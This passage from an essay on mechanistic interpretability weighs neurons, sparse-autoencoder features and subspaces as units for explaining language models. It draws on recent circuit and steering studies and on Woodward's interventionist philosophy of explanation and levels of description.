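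Using 300 pairs of prompts, the researchers estimated how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for the right verb, and put the highest-ranked units into a circuit. On 40 new pairs, they set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and measured the circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the model's preference with everything ablated and 1 is its preference when intact. They also measured completeness on the same scale by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and a completeness of 0 because ablating it removes the entire preference.

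Features had done better than neurons in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues attribute this to two choices. The first was to treat the entries of an MLP block's output as the neurons. Those entries have no special role in the computation, unlike the hidden units inside the block. Switching to the hidden units made circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other choice was the method for ranking units. Integrated Gradients, the usual one, changes a unit's activation in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on the other and averages the slope of the output along the way. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which replaces the model's non-linear operations with linear approximations and needs only one calculation of slopes. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the advantage of features disappeared. (RelP also ranked first among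 such methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but that concerns how to find circuits, not which units to build them from.)

The researchers also replicated a study of two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

When a circuit of neurons is as small and as faithful as a circuit of features, (P*) gives no reason to prefer the features, and the requirement that variables be distinct favors the neurons. A circuit of features can also include error, because a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly and the evaluation counted the leftover error as a unit of the circuit if it was important enough. An explanation that cites this error attributes part of the behavior to something nobody has described.

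The result concerns only the choice between a singular and a plural verb. It also shows that a comparison between units depends partly on the ranking method, since features came out ahead with one method but not with the other.

### How many neurons a model needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) considered all the predictions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at once. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block contains many small sub-blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

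A reply appeared on the forum LessWrong on November 28. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9% rise as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep to stay within it. The share of neurons falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in all, so the number it needs for each token is about 20 times higher. The number rises in every family of ordinary (dense) models in the study:

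| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The reply also questions how typical the 92.2% is. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. If its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, although it could stay within the budget with 12% if all the neurons were ranked together.

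The two sides measured different things, and both measurements can be right. For explanation, the number of causes matters more than their share of the model. Nobody can take in a list of 286,000 causes, and a list twenty times longer is no easier to understand because the model has also grown. But keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact on general text is a lot to explain. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for one contrast between verbs, and most explanations concern something closer to that. The counts for general text are weak evidence of how many neurons a model needs for one behavior, or of whether that number also grows with model size.

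The method has limits. Setting an activation to zero changes it least when it is already close to zero, so we would expect the weakest activations to be the safest to remove. There could also be a few tokens on which the weak activations matter a great deal, even though the average rise is only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai raises a further doubt about experts. Their neurons look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct words, but the router has already sorted the words. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. The router is then a background condition, and a claim about what such a neuron responds to holds only for the tokens it normally receives. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this is true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

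### One main job

Even if a neuron is one of the few that matter, it may do several unrelated things. Each sign of a neuron's activation is called a pole, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

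Cammarata thinks that much of what looks like a jumble of unrelated responses in a neuron is one function with extensions. For example, one neuron began in training as a detector of the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarizes another of Cammarata's claims, that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. If this is right, choosing between a feature and a neuron will often make little difference.

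Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be before one ignores it, and on what one counts as a single thing. The second is the familiar problem of grain, since "Iy" and "do it yourself" can count as one thing or two depending on how finely one divides them.

Tigges and colleagues reduce this freedom by sorting a neuron's activity by its causes and effects. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones it affected, then group activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was causally far more important than the others. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. Whether an explanation should mention the tornadoes depends on the explanandum. They matter for a text about storms but can be left out of an account of how the model completes "Denver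 is in".

### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that pushes the model toward the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes to the right answer when a prompt asks about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. A collection of the texts that activate it would include both computer security and the Bible. An automated description based on when the neuron is active does not mention "John".

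The design of an MLP block helps to explain why a neuron's output mixes fewer unrelated concepts than its input. A neuron with activation a adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a list of numbers fixed by training. It can add more or less of w, or subtract it as this one does, but it can't add anything else. Whether its output mixes unrelated concepts therefore depends on whether w does. Shone and Dunlap read such vectors with a tool called the J-lens. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the tool uses the Jacobian, a table of slopes, to estimate how a vector would change the final layer, then converts the result into scores for words. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

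Whether this neuron satisfies proportionality depends on whether one considers its inputs or its outputs. When the neuron's activity is the cause and the push toward "John" is the effect, stronger activity produces a stronger push whatever the text is about, so the description of the cause doesn't need to include the topic.

When the neuron's activity is the effect to be explained, neither "the text is about password cracking" nor "the text is about the Gospels" covers both prompts. Joining the two topics with "or" covers both, but it produces a lumped variable and probably a false claim, since many texts about hacking or the Bible have nothing to do with anyone called John. "The text calls for the name John" is a better explanation.

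Suppose, for example, that there are four equally common prompts, two about hacking and two about the Bible, and that one prompt on each topic calls for "John". The neuron is active on those two and silent on the others. Knowing the topic gives 0 bits of information about whether the neuron is active, because the neuron is active half the time on either topic. Knowing whether the text calls for "John" gives 1 bit, which is all the information there is about whether the neuron is active, and PROP is 1.

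Real prompts will be messier, and two examples can't establish a general pattern, just as scarlet and cyan couldn't for Sophie. A researcher would have to try other Johns, and other names in texts about hacking and the Bible. But the case suggests that some of the low scores of 2023 arose because researchers asked what a neuron responds to, when its effects followed a simpler pattern.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. In Woodward's terms, this is evidence of stability, because the receiving layer is part of the background.

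### Facts spread over many neurons

The "John" neuron helps the model recall who wrote the Gospel, but the model might still recall it without this neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that an experimenter usually has to alter many neurons before a model stops answering correctly. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider facts readable even though no single neuron holds them.

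If ten neurons each add 1 to the lead of "Paris" over its nearest rival, and the rest of the model subtracts 4.5 from that lead, "Paris" leads by 5.5. Silencing any five of the neurons leaves "Paris" ahead by 0.5, and silencing a sixth puts the rival ahead.

If the explanandum is whether the model answers "Paris", no neuron makes a difference by itself while the others are working. It would make one if five others were already silent. If the explanandum is the size of the lead, every one of the ten is a cause with an effect of 1. An experimenter who silences neurons one at a time and checks only the answer will conclude that none of them matters. (Later components may also compensate for a silenced neuron, which would hide its effect on the lead too.)

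Either way, an explanation that cites one neuron omits the other nine, so by (P*) the set of ten is the better cause. The total of their contributions explains this fact equally well, because once the total is fixed, it makes no difference which neurons supply it, as conditional irrelevance requires. If the ten neurons are all in one layer, the total is a direction in the space of that layer's hidden units, so the set of neurons and the one-dimensional subspace are two descriptions of the same cause.

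The set of ten neurons becomes more useful when there are more outputs to explain. If one neuron represents France and another represents capital cities, silencing the first should also affect questions about French food, and silencing the second should affect questions about Poland's capital. The total for "Paris" cannot show this. Hitchcock uses the example of a picture that fell from its hook to make the same point, that a more detailed cause can explain several effects together.

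Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against neighboring levels. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to one thing should check whether the other neurons can do the computation without it, and for facts they usually can. If the researcher instead finds a pattern across a whole population, the check is whether a few neurons are enough. Arora and colleagues did this for verbs and found that a few hundred neurons out of a whole model were enough.

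### Describing a unit and changing the output

Most of the arguments for features in 2023, and many of those for neurons in 2026, rest on how easily people or language models can describe a unit. Woodward's criteria concern what happens when someone changes the unit. A unit may do well by both standards or by only one.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable sparse autoencoders are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored each one for interpretability and steering. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each sampled feature from examples and use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. To score steering, they added the feature's direction to the activations and had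 a language model rate the results in the same way as AxBench.

The two scores agreed only weakly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated, was about 0.30. In a random pair of the autoencoders, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders (τ = 0.54), and at some lower levels of sparsity τ was slightly, though not reliably, negative.

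Wang and colleagues then amplified each feature, measured how much the model's confidence in its next word changed, and kept the features with the largest changes. Selecting features by this intervention improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among the autoencoders' selected features, interpretability and steering were no longer related. The study shows that a researcher can't use the interpretability score in place of the steering score. Because it compares whole autoencoders, it does not show directly that a good description of one feature doesn't help predict that feature's effects.

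A description can also match the inputs a feature responds to but mislead about the feature's effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that features tended to respond to only one concept, while each concept was spread across many features. But steering one feature often affected many concepts, even in idealized conditions.

Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the standard analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Meloux and colleagues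 recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

The same worry applies to the new work on neurons, though some of its tests address it better than others. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model a short description of a neuron, and the model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the passages that didn't activate it were random text, which is easy to distinguish from a passage about Colorado, for example.

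In a second, harder test, they removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a language model had guessed from the neuron's description alone. Where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. To succeed in this test, a description has to capture whatever about the neuron affects the output, so a fluent but irrelevant description would fail.

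In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output. They used those neurons' output vectors to steer several models, which worked about as well as steering with trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but generally better than keyword search.

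## Whether one level of description is best

Comparing neurons, features and subspaces makes sense only if different units can suit different explanations. Franklin-Hall and another philosopher of science, Brad Weslake, have argued that Woodward's account doesn't allow this. They say that if a good explanation is one that answers many what-if questions, then the best explanation of anything is always at the lowest level.

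### The argument for the lowest level

The argument has two premises:

1. The more what-if questions an explanation answers, the better it is.
2. The lowest-level theory of a system answers every what-if question that a coarser theory answers, and others besides.

It follows that the lowest-level explanation is always best, leaving aside practical matters such as how long it takes to work out.

Weslake supports the second premise by appealing to physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Any change in a gas's temperature is also a change in its molecules, so fundamental physics can already answer any question about temperature. Franklin-Hall compares two explanations of why a car speeds up. The first is that the driver pressed the gas pedal. The second describes the parts of the engine, so it also covers what would happen if pressing the pedal stopped working, for instance because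 someone had cut the fuel line. She writes that high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished" by the interventionist standard.

Neither philosopher welcomes this conclusion. Weslake believes that some coarse explanations would be better than those of physics even for someone with unlimited knowledge and computing power, and Franklin-Hall describes this belief as widely shared. They therefore take the argument to show that something is missing from interventionism. Proportionality was supposed to supply what is missing, which is why Franklin-Hall argued against it with her scarlet-or-cyan variable.

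### Woodward's reply

Woodward rejects the second premise. For him, a theory answers a what-if question only when someone displays the answer, for example by solving the theory's equations. He uses the examples of the stock market and superconductivity to argue that it isn't enough for an answer to exist in principle. He offers his criteria as a way to choose among explanations that people can actually produce.

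Woodward responds to the worry that this makes explanation depend on human weakness by comparing explanation to mathematics. Whether a valid proof exists and whether someone has produced it are different questions, but both have objective answers, even though people's abilities affect which proofs they produce. He adds that someone can display an explanation that no human can follow.

He also thinks the argument proves too much. Suppose physics would predict share prices better than any economic model if we could do the calculations. Predictive accuracy would then favor physics over economics too, and by the same reasoning we would have to stop using predictive accuracy to compare economic models with each other.

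Weslake proposes that a coarse explanation can be better because it also covers physically impossible systems. The ideal gas law, for instance, would also hold in a world where molecules obeyed Newton's mechanics instead of quantum mechanics. Woodward answers that it would also hold if little men carried the molecules around in the right way, and that this possibility adds nothing to our understanding of real gases. He emphasizes instead that real molecules have certain general features that lead to the law whatever their other details. By the same reasoning, a language model's copying procedure would not be a better explanation of the model just because some imaginary machine could run it.

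### Writing out every multiplication

Woodward's reply works for the stock market because we can't obtain the lowest-level account, but we can obtain one for a neural network, at least if the lowest level consists of multiplications and additions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the "straightforward explanation" of an output as a trace of every step by which the network f turns the input x into the output y. Such a trace is always available, and it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. They still consider it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

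Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* also points out that anyone can walk through a network's operations without learning whether it is fair or safe to deploy. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, warn against a "re-description fallacy", the idea that describing a language model as predicting tokens or multiplying matrices settles how it works. Their warning is a good objection to the slogan that a model is "just matrix multiplication". But a complete trace of a network's operations includes every causal step, so its flaw must be a different one.

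The most obvious problem with an explanation that lists every multiplication in a neural network is its length. A model with 7 billion parameters does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so a person checking one every second would need more than 200 years for a single token. But Woodward allows that an explanation can be displayed even if nobody can follow it, so length alone doesn't disqualify this one.

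A better objection is that a trace shows very little about how the answer depends on earlier values. The trace for "The capital of France is" records the values that occurred on one run. Each line shows how one number depends on two others, but the steps connecting those two to the answer are spread over billions of further lines. To find out what the model would have output if one activation had been different, a researcher must change that activation and recompute everything downstream, which produces another trace.

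The weights and the program determine the output for every prompt and every intervention, but nobody could write all these outputs down. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Woodward's distinction therefore also applies inside the network. A researcher can display any single output at the lowest level, but the pattern connecting the outputs exists only implicitly in the weights.

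If the explanandum is narrow, a researcher could print all the relevant traces. Suppose exchanging one subspace can make the model name the capital of any of 64 countries. The 64 traces contain this pattern, but a reader has to pick out the inserted activation and the answer from each trace to see it. A table with 64 rows and two columns would show the pattern at once, but it is already a coarse account because it leaves out the rest of each trace.

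Multiplications are not the lowest level either, since they are carried out by voltages in a computer chip, and the argument from physicalism would lead all the way down to particles. We can ignore the chip because a different one would give the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences. Anyone who is satisfied with a list of multiplications has therefore already accepted that an explanation may omit details that make no difference to what is being explained, and the same reasoning may allow them to omit many of the multiplications.

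### Reasons to prefer a coarser account

The comparison is harder when the lowest-level account includes a general rule. In the network that adds a, b and c, one account gives the output as c plus the sum stored at location L. Another lists every possible set of activations at L and gives the output for each combination of set and value of c. If conditional irrelevance holds, so that only the sum matters, the two accounts display the same dependence and rank equally under (P*).

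Woodward says the fine account is at worst less economical than the coarse one. If so, a preference for the coarse account must rest on economy or on something else that (P*) leaves out.

Economy is less simple than it sounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of it:

- Parsimony counts the things an explanation mentions.
- Conciseness is the length of the explanation itself.
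- Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it.

Conciseness, complexity and parsimony can rank explanations differently. A table of all 1,000 sums of three digits is much longer than the formula a + b + c, so the formula is more concise. But a one-line program can print the table, so the two have nearly the same complexity if complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces each. Parsimony is hard to measure because it is often unclear what counts as one thing. For example, a hundred-dimensional subspace could count as one variable or as a hundred.

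Ayonrinde and Jaburi value simplicity because they think simpler explanations are more likely to be true. That is a sensible reason when two theories conflict and nobody knows which is right, but it doesn't help with the adder, where both accounts are true. Any preference for the shorter account has to rest on what people can do with it, such as predicting the answer to a new sum in their heads or noticing when the network makes a mistake.

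A short explanation isn't necessarily useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. A useful explanation must be short when stated in terms its readers already know or can learn.

Woodward thinks the choice of level depends on the system as well as on convenience, because a coarse explanation may not exist even when a researcher wants one. In some systems, no small set of variables makes the remaining detail irrelevant, a situation the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff call "model chaos". For example, if a network's refusals depended on millions of activations in a way that no summary could capture, there would be no coarse explanation of them, however useful one would be.

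Some coarse variables might also be impossible for humans to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such concepts alien. They suggest that interpretability research depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. Its weaker form is that people could understand most of what is important in a network's behavior if they had the right explanations. They do not argue that the conjecture is true. Evidence that a variable makes the finer detail irrelevant would not support it, because a computer could find and test such a variable without anyone knowing what it stood for.

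### Conflicts between the criteria

(P*) ranks explanations "other things being equal", but other things are often not equal. A coarse variable may have a more stable relation to the effect than a fine one but give less control over it.

The network with two neurons can show this. Call the sum of the neurons s, and suppose that on ordinary prompts the output equals s. On some other prompts, a later part of the network responds more steeply and the output is 2s − 3. Compare two claims:

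| Claim | Ordinary prompts | Other prompts | Control over the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output equals s | True | False unless s = 3 | Seven values |
| The output reaches 3 when s does | True | True | Above or below 3 |

The claim that the output equals s gives finer control than the threshold claim but is less stable. An experimenter who relies on it and sets s to 5 will get an output of 5 on ordinary prompts but 7 on the others. The threshold claim holds on both kinds of prompt, but the experimenter can't use it to get an output of exactly 5.

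Neither claim is better in general. If exceeding 3 triggers a refusal and nothing else matters, the threshold is enough. If the output controls how strongly the model hedges its answer, the exact value matters and the experimenter has to find out which rule applies. Woodward gives no formula for weighing stability against control.

Sometimes a researcher can avoid the conflict by adding a variable for the type of prompt and stating both rules. The longer explanation is stable and precise, but it is useful only to people who can tell which type of prompt they have. The prompts on which a model behaves unusually may have nothing in common that anyone can describe.

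A similar conflict arises in real models. The copying circuits in Pythia can be described by their procedure, which gives a stable description, or by a list of connections, which predicts the effect of a particular ablation.

### Choosing what to explain

Many of these conflicts disappear once someone states exactly what they want to explain. Temperature and volume are enough to explain the pressure of a gas, but explaining how much heat it takes to warm the gas by one degree requires quantum mechanics. Neither description is better for gases in general.

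Woodward finds the same division of labor among models of biological neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model treats a neuron's membrane as an electrical circuit. It explains when the neuron will fire and how the shape of the impulse depends on the voltage across the membrane. It does not explain the molecular mechanism that opens and closes individual channels in the membrane. But nobody can calculate the behavior of the whole circuit from the molecules alone. Woodward cites a review that describes five such levels of model, each used to answer different questions.

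In practice, scientists can use higher-level models to answer some questions that they cannot answer with the lowest-level model, even for systems whose lowest level they understand well.

It also matters whether the explanandum is a single event or something that happens repeatedly. The formula for the field around a charged wire explains the part of the field due to the charge on the wire, and that part is the same for every similar wire. The formula does not give the exact field around any real wire, because real wires have flaws and other charges nearby. Explaining one actual field in every detail would require an enormous explanation, but Woodward doubts that a theory of explanation should forbid it.

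How much detail an explanation of a language model needs depends on what is being explained. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9137 on one prompt. Nearly every weight slightly influences the last digit, so a full explanation of this exact number might have to trace nearly the whole computation. Most of those influences are irrelevant to the model's general ability to name capitals.

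### One right level or several

Philosophers disagree about whether the facts determine a single best level of description once the explanandum is fixed. List and Menzies think they do, because on their account only a proportional variable is a cause. Woodward thinks the facts determine only which coarse descriptions lose nothing relevant to the explanandum. Several descriptions may meet this condition, and he still counts the exact fine state as a cause.

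Among those who write about networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to believing in a single right explanation. They hold that a trained network contains a unique "ur-explanation", an idealized account of its behavior in terms of the structures it has learned, and that researchers try to recover it. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the values it assigns to each layer match the network's actual activations.

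Their main argument is that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and still holds under interventions, its success would be a miracle unless it were at least roughly true. This is a fair reason to believe a successful explanation, but it does not show that only one can succeed. Thermodynamics and the theory of molecules, for example, both make excellent predictions about gases. Faithfulness alone cannot be used to choose the level either, because the complete trace matches every activation perfectly and would always be selected.

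They also say in the same paper that the best explanation depends on who wants it, partly because people have different goals and partly because they start with different concepts and assumptions. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". As an example of a starting assumption, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. This dependence is compatible with a unique ur-explanation if researchers are describing that explanation and their goals determine how much of it to report. But then they cannot use its uniqueness to decide which level to choose.

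Goals may matter less than this suggests, because changing the goal often changes the explanandum. A researcher who wants to guarantee safety is explaining the model's behavior on nearly all prompts, including strange ones, while a researcher who wants to steer the model is explaining an average tendency. We can also include the required precision in the explanandum, for example by asking what fixes the probability of a refusal to within one percentage point. The remaining factor is the reader's knowledge, since two people who want to explain the same thing to the same precision can need different explanations if only one of them knows what a subspace is.

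Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for the "One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them shows the real structure of life. A neuron's firing is a single step in a mechanism at one level and, at the level below, a mechanism made up of ion channels opening and closing. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers' practical goals largely determine which level matters most, and that understanding a network may require several models that cut across one another.

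If several levels of description are legitimate, some apparent failures of sparse autoencoders are harmless. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and researchers have worried about which version is correct. On this view, both can be correct, just as "dog" and "poodle" are both legitimate categories.

This seems right about splitting, but it doesn't justify the differences in features between random seeds. Dictionaries of the same size do not describe the network at different levels, and no research goal is a reason to prefer one seed over another.

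Millière and Buckner also accept several levels. They compare interpretability to neuroscience, where researchers look for mechanisms at many levels, and say that interpretability aims mainly at the algorithmic level. The term comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. But choosing the algorithmic level does not determine how detailed a description should be because, as Millière and Buckner note, researchers can draw a network's graph with either attention heads or individual neurons as its nodes.

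Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* separates three meanings of "level." The word can refer to parts and wholes, to which variables one can ignore when explaining others, or to what people are able to calculate. These meanings often coincide, but not always. For example, nuclei and electrons are both parts of molecules. Chemists can ignore the forces inside a nucleus once they know its mass and charge, but they still need to consider the electrical behavior of the electrons. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network might need only one neuron from an MLP block. An explanation can therefore combine large and small parts.

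Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should look for robust patterns that underlie a system's behavior and are relevant to the question at hand, whether these involve single neurons, circuits or subspaces. Researchers can then break each function down into simpler ones, which gives a description at several levels. For example, CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Pointing out that the label influenced the result would not explain why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers found that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding is about individual neurons, but it explains a mistake of the whole system and predicts that labels will cause it to misclassify other objects too.
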